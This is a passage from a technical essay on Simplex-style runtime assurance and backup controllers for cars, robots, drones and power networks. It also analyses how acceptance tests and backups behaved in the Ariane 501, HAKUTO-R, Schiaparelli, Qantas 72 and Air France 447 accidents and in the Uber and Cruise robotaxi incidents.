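A control system is harder to test, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Simplex checks instead whether the backup could still keep the system safe after the command. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, call the set of states from which it could do so the recoverable region. In each control cycle:

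1. The primary, which Simplex researchers call the advanced controller, proposes a command. It may contain neural networks that nobody has verified.
2. The switching logic calculates where the command would take the system.
3. If the system would stay inside the recoverable region, the switching logic lets the command through, even if it is a poor one.
4. If the system would leave the region, the verified backup takes over while the system is still inside.

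The primary can therefore pass the test while doing its job poorly, but only if the backup can still recover. If the region is correct, the system stays safe whatever the primary does.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance, and aviation has a standard for it, ASTM F3269, which describes how to surround a complex function with monitors that can hand over control to simpler recovery functions.

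### When a car has to switch

Suppose a car's backup can only brake. If the car travels at speed v, the brakes take time t to act and then slow it at a rate a, it needs this distance to stop:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 2 + 10 = 12 metres to stop, so the backup must take over at least that far from an obstacle. At 5 metres per second, the car needs 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 metres.

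Slowing down can therefore restore the safety margin without weakening the test, as in the earlier example of the car in fog. Suppose fog limited the sensors to 8 metres and engineers instead loosened the test so that the car could continue at 10 metres per second. If an obstacle appeared at the edge of the car's view, the car would hit it at about 6 metres per second.

The switching logic also has to allow for the time between checks. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, a car travelling at 10 metres per second could pass one check at 12.5 metres and be only 11.5 metres away at the next. The logic must therefore switch at 13 metres, or at 13.7 metres if the primary controller could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared between checks.

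Braking is not a suitable backup for every machine. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with something. The robot may need to lower its load before stopping, and the recoverable region must then include only states from which it has time to do so.

### Loosening the test with a proof

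The recoverable region can be too small because programs that verify a controller usually enclose its possible movements in simple shapes that are larger than necessary, and these errors build up. Suppose the proof covers the car at 10 metres per second only if it is at least 15 metres from an obstacle. If the primary brings the car to 14 metres at that speed, the backup takes over needlessly, which is a false rejection.

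Maderbacher and colleagues reduce such rejections during operation. When the primary proposes a command that would take the system out of the region, the backup takes over and the computer analyses the state that the command would have produced. If it can prove that the backup would have been safe from there, it expands the region to include that state and those the backup would reach from it. The next time, the switching logic lets the command through. If the proof fails, the computer looks for a short series of commands that would return the system to the known region and adds this series to the backup. The researchers applied the method to an autonomous racing car.

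This is a weakened test because it passes commands that it used to reject, but it has a proof for every state it newly accepts. Lowering a confidence threshold provides no such proof. The proof still relies on a model of the vehicle, and the extra margin in the original test may have compensated for errors in that model. If the brakes achieve only 4 metres per second squared instead of 5, the car needs 14.5 metres to stop, which is within the cautious limit of 15 metres but beyond the exact limit of 12.

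The safety rule can include deadlines as well as forbidden states. For example, engineers could require the car to leave a junction within a certain time, which would rule out a backup that stops there and waits.

### Switching back

In the traditional Simplex design, the backup stays in control after a switch. This is reasonable for a drone that is about to land, but a robotaxi that has braked for a plastic bag needs to resume normal driving. Neural Simplex (2019) returns control to a neural network and retrains it after it proposes an unsafe command. Its developers tested it on a rover crossing an obstacle field and on an artificial pancreas. Luo and colleagues (2023) used a driving simulator to test Dynamic Simplex, which plans ahead to decide when to return control.

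If the system switches back too readily, it may alternate between the two controllers. Suppose a car following a slow lorry switches to its backup whenever the gap falls below 12 metres, and back to its primary controller as soon as the gap exceeds 12 metres. The backup slows the car and the gap grows, then the primary speeds up until the gap is too small again. The repeated braking is uncomfortable and could surprise the driver behind. Rapid switching can also make a system unstable even if each controller would be stable on its own.

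Engineers can reduce this by requiring a larger margin for switching back, such as 17 metres, and a minimum time under the backup's control. Both measures keep the system in a degraded mode for longer. Reaching that margin also doesn't show that the primary controller can now handle the input that caused the switch.

### Preparing landing plans before an alarm

A drone has to land somewhere, and the safest place depends on what is below it. Engineers often choose emergency responses in advance or rely on a person to choose one. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, use large language and vision models instead. Since these models take several seconds to respond, the system, called FORTRESS, does the slow work before an emergency:

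1. Engineers describe a general strategy, such as landing on an empty flat roof. During normal flight, a vision-language model marks suitable places in the camera image, and the system stores their positions.
2. A language model lists general dangers, such as high temperatures or people nearby.
3. An embedding model turns descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar meanings have similar numbers. The system uses these to measure how close known safe scenes are to each danger, and sets a threshold that most safe scenes pass.
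4. When a monitor raises an alarm, the system looks for a path to a stored landing place that avoids obstacles and any area too close in meaning to a danger. If it finds none, it tries another place or strategy.

A ladder and a person may both be safe for a robot to approach, but a person on a ladder is close in meaning to "worker injury", so the system can detect this danger even if its data contain no accidents.

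Ganai and colleagues tested this recognition on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. They compared embedding models with reasoning models from early 2025 that judged each scene on the spot.

| Method | Dangerous scenes missed | Safe scenes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 18% | 2% |
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 41% | 13% |
| o3-mini, asked on the spot | 5% | 20% |
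| o4-mini, asked on the spot | 0% | 30% |

FORTRESS with Qwen2 had the highest accuracy when the researchers gave both kinds of error equal weight. But it missed more dangers than either reasoning model in the table, so it is the better choice only if avoiding needless detours matters enough. Performance in one setting also did not reliably predict performance in another. Voyage AI's model did best on invented descriptions of scenes at sea, where it missed 3% of the dangers and Qwen2 missed 22%.

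On the drone's computer, finding landing places took about 6 seconds and listing dangers took 4 to 16 seconds, depending on the model. After an alarm, checking for dangers took about 0.01 seconds and planning a path took 1.3 seconds on average. A drone that can hover has time for this, but a car travelling at 10 metres per second would cover 13 metres during the planning. It needs 12 metres to stop, so it would have to start braking before planning a path.

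In a simulated city, FORTRESS produced successful and safe landing plans more often than two earlier methods that the researchers had adapted for the comparison. It also planned landings for a real drone, but a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, so this trial did not test whether the drone could land safely if its own navigation failed.

### A ladder of fallback steps

Some systems have several backups and try them in a fixed order. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, describe a robot whose learned models propose several actions and rank them by expected progress and risk. A separate set of fixed checks rejects any action that would break a rule, such as one that would leave the robot unable to stop in time. The learned ranking cannot override these checks. If no action passes, the robot uses a ladder of four steps:

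1. It stops with a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
2. It backs up to the last position from which an action passed the checks.
3. It generates more possible actions over a shorter period and checks them again.
4. It asks a person to take control remotely.

The robot is supposed to go down the list until a step succeeds. Success presumably means that the robot can continue its task, because if stopping always counted as success, the robot would never try the other three steps.

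The researchers ran simulated robot tasks, 600 times for each configuration:

| Configuration | Completed the task | Collided | Got stuck | Used the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Fixed checks, no ranking | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Ranking, no fixed checks | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| Fixed checks and ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

The checks greatly reduced collisions but left the robot stuck more often. Adding the ranking reduced both problems without weakening the checks, because the robot more often chose a useful action from those that passed. If the test rejects too many actions, engineers may therefore do better to improve the primary's proposals than to loosen the test. The 7-point gain in completed tasks over the checks alone was statistically significant, but the 3-point gain over the ranking alone was not.

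Zhong and colleagues argue that developers should publish how often a robot uses each step, because a robot that avoids collisions by constantly stopping is of little use. They report only the combined rate in their own results, so the 8% in the last row could be mostly brief stops or mostly calls to a person, which would have very different consequences.

### Switching when the primary is unsure

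Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, tested switching between controllers in simulated local power networks. The primary controller is a learned program that controls generators, batteries and other equipment. Several neural networks predict the results of the action it proposes. If their predictions differ too much, the system treats the situation as unfamiliar and switches to a conventional optimisation program, which looks for the cheapest action within the power network's limits. This backup is slower and plans only one step ahead.

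Zhang set the threshold using simulated situations in which the primary had performed badly. Zhang then took a threshold that missed 10% of these situations, tested it on new situations, and compared it with a looser threshold that missed 20%. The table shows how much of the excess penalty for breaking voltage and load limits was removed by switching to the backup in critical situations. The excess is measured against a reference controller.

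| Bad situations missed when setting the threshold | Episodes that used the backup | Excess cost removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

Weakening the test by loosening its threshold reduced use of the backup by about a fifth but doubled the remaining excess cost, from 6% to 12%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how important it is to avoid running the slower backup.

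The backup also succeeded partly because the system used it so often. If the system had switched at random in 75.8% of episodes, and the backup had always removed the whole excess, it would have removed about 76% of the excess on average. Choosing when to switch therefore added about 18 percentage points, or about 26 with the looser threshold.

The disagreement score also separated harmful surprises from harmless ones better than conventional detectors did. Four conventional detectors recognised unfamiliar episodes almost as well, but their scores had little or no positive correlation with how badly the primary controller performed. The disagreement score had a correlation of 0.61 with the loss of reward and 0.46 with the excess penalty for broken limits. These results supply some of the information that the 2018 proposal needed but did not provide, although the correlations are too weak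 to identify every harmful case.

### Handing a delivery van to a remote operator

*Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for a parcel van that can pass control to a person in a remote centre. The van would drive itself to the delivery area, meet a courier there and move between stops while the courier delivered parcels on foot. The researchers evaluated the handover in a laboratory and on a test track.

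The van has two acceptance tests. One calculates a zone ahead of the van from its speed and steering, then counts the lidar points inside it. More than a set number counts as an obstacle. The other measures the sharpness of the camera image, which falls if leaves cover the lens or the light is poor. If either test fails, the van switches to a safer driving mode. The modes are full autonomy, limited autonomy, manual or remote driving, and an emergency stop.

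In another example, a car on a motorway approaches a stationary vehicle that partly blocks its lane. The remote operator reduces the car's speed while it passes, then restores full autonomy. The operator decides when to switch back, which avoids rapid switching but requires their attention.

The operator is more useful for deciding what to do after the van has slowed or stopped than for avoiding a collision. If the operator needs 5 seconds to understand the situation, a van travelling at 10 metres per second covers 50 metres in that time. The design also assumes a fast and reliable data connection. The van must therefore be able to reach a safe state by itself.

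Neither test directly checks for unfamiliar scenes, so a sharp image of something the software has never seen passes the camera test. Requiring more lidar points to register an obstacle would reduce false alarms from rain or leaves but could also make the van miss a thin pole. Aniculaesei and colleagues treat every failed test as critical and leave less serious failures to future work, so their van has no rule for weakening a test after a harmless unexpected input.

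### Which assumptions an unknown input can break

The Simplex guarantee covers any mistake by the primary, including a wild steering command in response to an unfamiliar image. But it holds only if the backup's model of the world is right, the sensors measure the system's state correctly, and the switch happens in time. An unknown input can make any of these conditions fail. The table shows what happens if the car in the braking example switches at 12 metres, as its rule requires.

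| Assumption | What goes wrong | Result at 10 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right | Ice halves the braking to 2.5 metres per second squared | The car hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second |
| The sensors are right | The obstacle is 3 metres closer than measured | The car hits it at about 5.5 metres per second |
| The switch is in time | The delay grows from 0.2 to 1 second | The car hits it at about 9 metres per second |

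*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses errors in the model. Damage can change how a machine moves, so a recoverable region calculated for the undamaged machine may no longer be valid. The design compares the machine's actual movement with the model's prediction and switches to the backup if the difference becomes too large, even if the machine is still well inside the region. On an icy road, such a monitor could detect during gentle braking that the car was slowing less than expected. The backup is designed to tolerate a limited change, such as extra friction from a damaged wheel.

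This extends the guarantee, but engineers must still know in advance how large the change could be, and failures must not follow each other too quickly. Wang and colleagues also assume that the sensors and the machinery that carries out commands keep working.

Sensor errors are a particular problem for unknown inputs because the switching logic may use the same perception software as the primary controller. If that software doesn't recognise an overturned lorry as an obstacle, the primary controller drives towards it and the switching logic never triggers the braking program, even if that program has been perfectly verified. The switching logic therefore needs a source of information that is unlikely to miss the same object, such as a lidar check that detects anything solid without having to identify it.

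Unfamiliar scenes can also delay the switch. Searching for a safe path may take longer when there are many obstacles, and analyzing an image may take longer when it is crowded. Sha requires engineers to verify that the backup runs on time and that faults in the primary cannot corrupt it. In the design by Zhong and colleagues, the fixed checks run on the robot in 14 milliseconds, while the learned ranking typically takes 590 milliseconds. If the ranking is late, the robot continues without it, which may reduce performance but does not delay the checks.

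A danger may also be missing from the safety rule. A rule against collisions does not stop a car from driving into floodwater. A backup can therefore meet its specification and still be unsafe, as can the possibly perfect channel in a nuclear plant. Zhong and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover a transparent obstacle or a person who steps into the robot's path after the check. Such gaps matter, as shown by the 3% of simulated episodes that ended in a collision despite the checks. FORTRESS can add dangers that its engineers did not list, but it relies on learned models to recognise them, which makes the rule broader but less certain.

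Hodge and colleagues point out that engineers cannot assume safety guarantees hold outside the conditions they designed the system for. Simplex lets engineers use an unverified primary controller, but the backup and the switching logic still have to work in conditions nobody anticipated.

### Surprises chosen by the researchers

The researchers chose the surprises in all these tests. Zhang's tests included false sensor readings, sudden increases in demand, lost solar power and real electricity records from London. This is an unusually wide range, but the system set its threshold using different episodes of some of the same kinds of simulated disturbance. Ganai and colleagues invented the dangerous scenes for boats and cars, so the results show how well the system recognises dangers the researchers could describe.

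A simulator can also give a backup better information than it would have in service. If an attacker falsifies a power network's measurements, a backup optimisation program that uses the same measurements may choose a harmful action too. A simulation that gives the program the true values would make switching look safer than it is.

Physical trials include real sensors and delays, but they cover fewer situations than simulations do. Engineers can use a test track to check that a van switches to its backup when someone covers its camera, but not to measure how often the van will meet an obstacle that its lidar test misses. Even 600 independent simulated runs without a collision would show only that the collision rate was below about 0.5% in the situations tested, with 95% confidence.

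Researchers could make these tests more realistic by having a separate team choose the surprises, as in the Monopoly experiments, and keep them secret until the engineers have set their thresholds.

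## Accident investigations in spaceflight and aviation

Accidents expose systems to unexpected inputs that no one chose, and investigators can often reconstruct from recorded data how each test and backup handled them. The five official investigations below concern a rocket, two landers and two airliners. None of these craft could stop safely when a test rejected its input or accepted a wrong one.

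### Ariane 501

The Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traces the failure to software inherited from Ariane 4. Part of this software aligned the rocket's motion sensors on the launch pad. It had no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds, because on Ariane 4 this let engineers quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and a value related to this velocity grew far larger than the engineers had expected.

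The software tried to convert the value into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767, and the conversion caused an error. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error. They protected four but left three unprotected, including this one, because they believed these three could not grow that large and wanted to limit the computer's workload. The specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any error, on the assumption that errors came from broken hardware.

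The rocket carried two of these units, one active and one in reserve, with identical hardware and software. The reserve unit shut down first, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air broke it apart.

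In this accident, an overly strict error check shut down two working units, and no check stopped the main computer from using a diagnostic message to steer.

Weakening the error check would probably have saved the flight. The software could have replaced the excessive value with the largest permitted one and continued running, much as the modified servers in Rinard and colleagues' experiments did after a memory error. This would not have harmed guidance, because the alignment result no longer mattered. Lions points out that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's orientation, and the board recommended that no sensor should stop sending "best effort data". A backup with different software might also have survived, if its programmers had not made the same assumption about velocity.

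### HAKUTO-R Mission 1

The Japanese company ispace tried to land a spacecraft in the Moon's Atlas Crater on 26 April 2023. As the lander crossed the crater's rim, the ground beneath it dropped by about 3 kilometres, so its measured altitude rose sharply. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the measurement differed from the lander's estimate by more than the engineers had expected.

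A filter in the software rejected any altitude reading that was too far from the estimate. It classified the correct reading as a sensor fault and blocked the sensor's data from then on. SpaceNews reported that Ryo Ujiie, the company's chief technology officer, described this as a deliberate protection against sensor failure.

The backup on ispace's lander was an altitude estimate that the software calculated from motion sensors. It differed in design from the laser rangefinder, but motion sensors cannot detect that the ground has dropped away. The estimate reached zero while the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. The drop at the crater rim explains about 3 kilometres of this error, and ispace does not account for the rest.

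By then the lander had slowed to less than 1 metre per second, and at that speed it would have needed more than 80 minutes to reach the ground. It ran out of fuel, fell, and hit the surface at more than 100 metres per second.

The company originally planned to land on Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters, but changed the site after completing the critical design review in February 2021. Its later simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. The filter might have worked well over the plain, but the change of site made a crater rim, an ordinary feature of the Moon, an unknown input for this software.

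Accepting the reading would probably have led to a landing, since the lander's guidance and control otherwise worked until the end. But raising the filter's limit above 3 kilometres would also have let through errors of that size from a broken sensor. The software could instead have monitored the rejected readings for longer. Once the lander had passed the rim, they should have fallen at the same rate as the lander, a pattern that a broken sensor would be unlikely to produce. The software could also have reassessed the sensor when the scheduled landing time passed without a touchdown.

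### Schiaparelli

Schiaparelli was a European Space Agency (ESA) lander that reached Mars on 19 October 2016. When its parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, the lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the published version of the inquiry report, explains that the sensor then raised a flag to signal that it had reached its limit. The engineers expected this flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted longer. Until it cleared, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the maximum rate, when it was swinging back and forth. This put the estimated orientation off by about 165 degrees, so the software treated the lander as almost upside down.

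The error had no serious effect until the radar came on about a minute later. The software calculated altitude from the distance r that the radar measured and the estimated angle θ between the radar beam and the vertical:

altitude = r × cos θ

At an angle of 165 degrees, a measured distance of 4 kilometres gives an altitude of 4 × (−0.97), or about −3.9 kilometres.

One acceptance test, which compared the radar with the motion sensors, did detect the problem when the two disagreed for more than 5 seconds. The software then used the radar data anyway, because the engineers had reasoned that the lander could not land without them. The engineers had therefore planned in advance to weaken the test. They had not included a plausibility check on the altitude, although a negative altitude is impossible. The calculated orientation was impossible too, because an upside-down lander could not have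 received radar echoes from the ground.

The lander had no backup for its orientation estimate. The project had given up duplicate electronics because it was short of money, and the software had no alternative mode for landing with doubtful data.

Because the calculated altitude was below zero, the Schiaparelli lander released its parachute early. It also fired its thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. It fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at roughly 150 metres per second.

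Even with a strict test, the lander would still have needed the radar and a replacement for its faulty orientation estimate. Tolker-Nielsen reports that the board thought a landing was still possible with the lander's existing equipment. For example, the radar could have shown how far the lander was tilted from the vertical, and a suitable backup mode could then have guided it down.

The engineers behind the HAKUTO-R and Schiaparelli landers had assumed that any disagreement between the distance sensor and the onboard estimate meant the sensor was faulty. On both landers, the sensor was right and the estimate was wrong. Both crashed, HAKUTO-R after its software rejected the sensor and Schiaparelli after its software overrode the acceptance test and used the sensor's readings.

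Tolker-Nielsen recommends additional checks, including that the altitude is not negative, fits the planned timeline, and does not change by kilometres within a second. The last check would have caught Schiaparelli's error and prevented the accident, but it resembles the filter that rejected HAKUTO-R's correct reading. It could therefore cause an accident over different terrain.

### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three flight data units began to send brief false values, called spikes, in all its measurements. The manufacturers had not foreseen this kind of sensor fault. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation summary, *In-flight upset* (2011), the unit sent false air data to other systems as valid.

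The important measurement was the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls, meaning that it loses much of its lift. ATSB describes how the flight control computers checked this angle:

1. They compared the readings from the three units 25 times a second and normally used the average of units 1 and 2.
2. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the median of the three readings, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
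3. If a reading stayed too far from the median for more than 1 second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
4. Otherwise, at the end of the 1.2 seconds, they took the average of the current readings from units 1 and 2 without comparing it with the third.

A short spike could therefore start the 1.2-second period, and a second spike at the end of it would pass unchecked. In the reconstruction of the first dive, a false reading of 50.6 degrees from unit 1 and a true reading of 2.3 degrees from unit 2 averaged about 26 degrees. The computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed its nose down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots could not control the aircraft's pitch.

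The median of the three readings would have been close to 2.3 degrees. The designers avoided the median because the sensors for units 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the aircraft. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both sensors could be wrong by a similar amount, which would make the median wrong too.

The aircraft had three primary flight control computers with identical software. After the first dive, a fault monitor transferred control of the elevators, which raise or lower the nose, from computer 1 to computer 2. Less than three minutes later, more spikes caused a second, milder dive with computer 2 in control. That computer had the same gap in its test and was still receiving data from the faulty unit.

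The two dives injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members. Twelve people were seriously injured. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed safely.

Switching off the faulty unit would probably have prevented the dives, since the other two worked throughout the flight. Another Qantas A330 had the same fault on 27 December 2008, after Airbus had issued a new procedure. Its crew switched off the unit's air data 28 seconds after the fault began, and the aircraft did not dive.

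Airbus also made the test stricter. The ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* reports that the new software no longer holds the old value for 1.2 seconds and rejects an oscillating source for the rest of the flight. Permanent rejection makes sense on an aircraft with two other sources, but it was disastrous for HAKUTO-R, whose only other source of altitude was its own estimate.

The accident also shows a risk in the Ariane board's advice that sensors should always send their best data. The Qantas unit kept sending data, some of it badly wrong. The advice is safe only if the receiving computer can recognise and reject bad values.

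### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, which measure the air pressure used to calculate airspeed. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority.

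The aircraft's flight control computers normally use the median of three airspeeds. They reject one that differs too much from the other two, and if those two then disagree, they reject them as well. A fall in airspeed of more than 30 knots in one second also counts as a failure. The test worked as intended on this flight, because the airspeeds were unreliable. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode that warns of a stall but does not prevent one.

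The crew was the backup, but the captain was on a rest break, so two co-pilots had to take over without warning. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet while losing speed. The continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Neither co-pilot recognized the stall, nor did the captain, who returned less than a minute after the warning began. The aircraft hit the sea about four minutes and 20 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

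The original problem lasted only a fraction of that time. The left display was correct again after 29 seconds, and all three airspeeds agreed about a minute after the disconnection. By then the aircraft was working, but the crew was losing control of it.

### Why the sudden handover failed

The procedure for unreliable airspeed was to switch off the automatic systems and set a known pitch and thrust, which keep the aircraft stable without an airspeed reading. All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, but they did not connect the problem with the procedure.

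BEA explains what such a handover requires. The signs of the problem must be noticeable and credible enough to interrupt whatever the crew is doing. Pilots must be able to identify the problem quickly, know the first actions by heart, and receive no information that suggests different actions. Several of these conditions were missing:

- One alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning, which made other sounds harder to notice.
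- The flight director, a display that shows pilots which way to steer, disappeared and later returned with a command to raise the nose slightly.
- The pilot at the controls may have mistaken the shaking of the stall for a sign of excessive speed.

A second acceptance test in the software treats angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to work. The aircraft was falling with its nose raised, and the measured speeds dropped so low that the stall warning stopped although the stall continued. When the pilot lowered the nose, as he needed to do to recover, the speeds became valid and the warning returned. BEA concluded that these interruptions probably made it harder for the captain to understand the situation.

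A weaker airspeed test would have been dangerous, because it could have let the autopilot act on a reading more than 200 knots too low. It might have been better to switch to a degraded mode that held a safe pitch and thrust until valid airspeed readings returned, since this kind of icing usually lasts only one or two minutes. In principle, a program could take those settings from the same table that pilots use. Freezing the controls would not have been enough, because the crew had reduced the target speed shortly before, leaving the engines at 84% when level flight required 95%.

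Pilots can respond well to a sudden handover, as they did on Qantas 72. The autopilot on that flight also disconnected without warning, and the pilots faced numerous false alarms and two dives, but the ATSB found their responses timely and appropriate. They had an advantage over the Air France crew because two of their three data units kept working correctly.

### Comparing the five cases

| Case | What the test did | What the backup did | What would probably have worked better |
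|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 501 | Shut down a working unit over an irrelevant value | Identical unit had already shut down | Weaken the test: continue despite the error |
| HAKUTO-R Mission 1 | Rejected a correct altitude | Estimate was wrong by about 5 kilometres | Weaken the test: accept the reading after watching it for longer |
| Schiaparelli | Detected a conflict, then let the data through | No backup | Switch: find the orientation by radar |
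| Qantas 72 | Passed false angles | Second computer repeated the error | Switch: turn off the faulty unit and use the other two |
| Air France 447 | Rejected false airspeeds | Crew stalled the aircraft | Switch to a degraded mode with fixed pitch and thrust |

Weakening the test would probably have helped on Ariane 501 and HAKUTO-R, where the software rejected something harmless or correct. A weakened test contributed to the loss of Schiaparelli and would have been dangerous on Air France 447, because the data were wrong in both cases. This fits the 2018 proposal's rule, but the software on these craft had no reliable way to tell harmless unexpected inputs from harmful ones. For example, a 3-kilometre jump in measured altitude could have come from a crater rim or a broken rangefinder.

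Both replicas failed in the way that Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts for identical programs. The alternates failed for other reasons. HAKUTO-R's estimate lacked information about the terrain, and the Air France crew had too little time to understand the situation. A backup of a different design was therefore not enough in either case.

### Successes that nobody investigates

Accident investigators can determine in great detail how a failure happened. The Ariane board recovered both units, read their memories, and reproduced the failure by running the software with the flight's actual trajectory. For Qantas 72, Airbus simulated different spikes until the elevator movements matched the recorded ones, which showed that the decisive spike in the first dive lasted between 0.4 and 1 second.

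The alternative outcomes in the table are less certain, because in most cases nobody could test them on the same flight. The Qantas flight of December 2008 comes closest to a test, since its crew used the other response to the same fault and turned the unit off. But the aircraft might not have dived even with the unit on, since in September 2006 another crew left a faulty unit's air data on for 30 minutes without a dive.

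Accident reports also cannot show how often each response works. If a filter like HAKUTO-R's rejects a broken sensor and the craft lands safely, nobody is likely to publish an investigation. Tolker-Nielsen notes that Schiaparelli would probably have landed if its flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, and that its other weaknesses would then probably never have been discovered.

The ATSB had better figures than most investigators. The fault in the data units appeared on three known flights in more than 128 million hours of operation, and it caused a dive on one of them. But three flights are too few to estimate the risk of a dive when the fault occurs. If the flights were comparable, the 95% confidence interval for that risk is about 1% to 91%. There may also have been other cases. The manufacturers told the ATSB that they would probably not hear of such an event if ground tests then found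 no fault in the unit.

BEA also examined reports from crews in 17 events similar to Air France 447. These crews rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and many doubted the stall warning, but they survived. The mistakes on Air France 447 were therefore not unique to its crew. One accident and 17 survivals do not give a failure rate for sudden handovers, because crews that handled the problem easily may never have reported it.

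## Incident records of driverless car fleets

Each accident in the previous section involved a single craft, but a robotaxi company runs thousands of cars on the same software with one shared group of remote workers. A power cut or a flood can therefore give hundreds of primaries the same unknown input at once. The evidence on how such fleets respond comes mainly from recall reports, public hearings and a federal investigation.

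### How a driverless car handles doubt

When its software has low confidence, a driverless car can proceed under its own rules, slow down, request help from a remote worker or move to a safe state. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote agents answer specific requests from the software rather than watching the cars continuously, and the software can use or reject their advice. The median one-way delay between car and agent is about 0.15 seconds for US centres and 0.25 seconds for centres abroad. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one per 43 cars. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car.

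Interiano (2026) told Senator Edward Markey in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless lorries also ask remote workers for advice about problems such as unusual road closures. If nobody answers, the lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility told Markey in its own letter that its remote agents can approve manoeuvres the car proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour. An agent who does this in effect weakens the car's acceptance test for one manoeuvre, although the software still has to validate the choice.

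Engineers call a car's safe state a "minimal risk condition". SAE J3016, the standard that sets out the levels of driving automation, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not continue its trip. A Level 4 system must be able to reach this condition without a person's help, and Waymo classifies its own system as Level 4.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the definition needs a minimum standard for where and how the car stops. He says a car that waits for help in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not have stopped, arguably belongs in Level 3, which still relies on a person as the backup.

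Where a car can stop after a fault also depends on its hardware. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) point out in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* that a car that must keep driving in a degraded mode may need different equipment from one that only has to stop. A car that can still brake but not steer reliably may have to stop in the middle of a junction.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that several companies' cars pull over if they cannot contact a remote agent in time. Markey's staff object that this assumes the car can reach the roadside without the guidance it has just requested.

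### Two earlier accidents

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and then did not brake for another second. Uber had programmed this delay because the software produced many false alarms.

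The one-second delay weakened the acceptance test because it let the car continue through an alarm that would otherwise have triggered braking. The car was travelling at about 18 metres per second, so firm braking of 6 metres per second squared during that second would have slowed it to 12 metres per second and reduced the energy of the impact by more than half. Uber relied on the person behind the wheel as the backup, but she was looking at her phone. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was also unavailable, because Uber had disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving.

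In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi seriously injured a pedestrian while trying to reach a safe state. Another car had hit her and thrown her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped, but its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so it started to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. The law firm Quinn Emanuel described these events in a report that Cruise commissioned, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

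The car would have been far safer staying where it was. The pull-over manoeuvre was a backup, but it relied on the primary system's incorrect assessment of what had just happened. Cruise later lost its permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, according to a California State Assembly paper.

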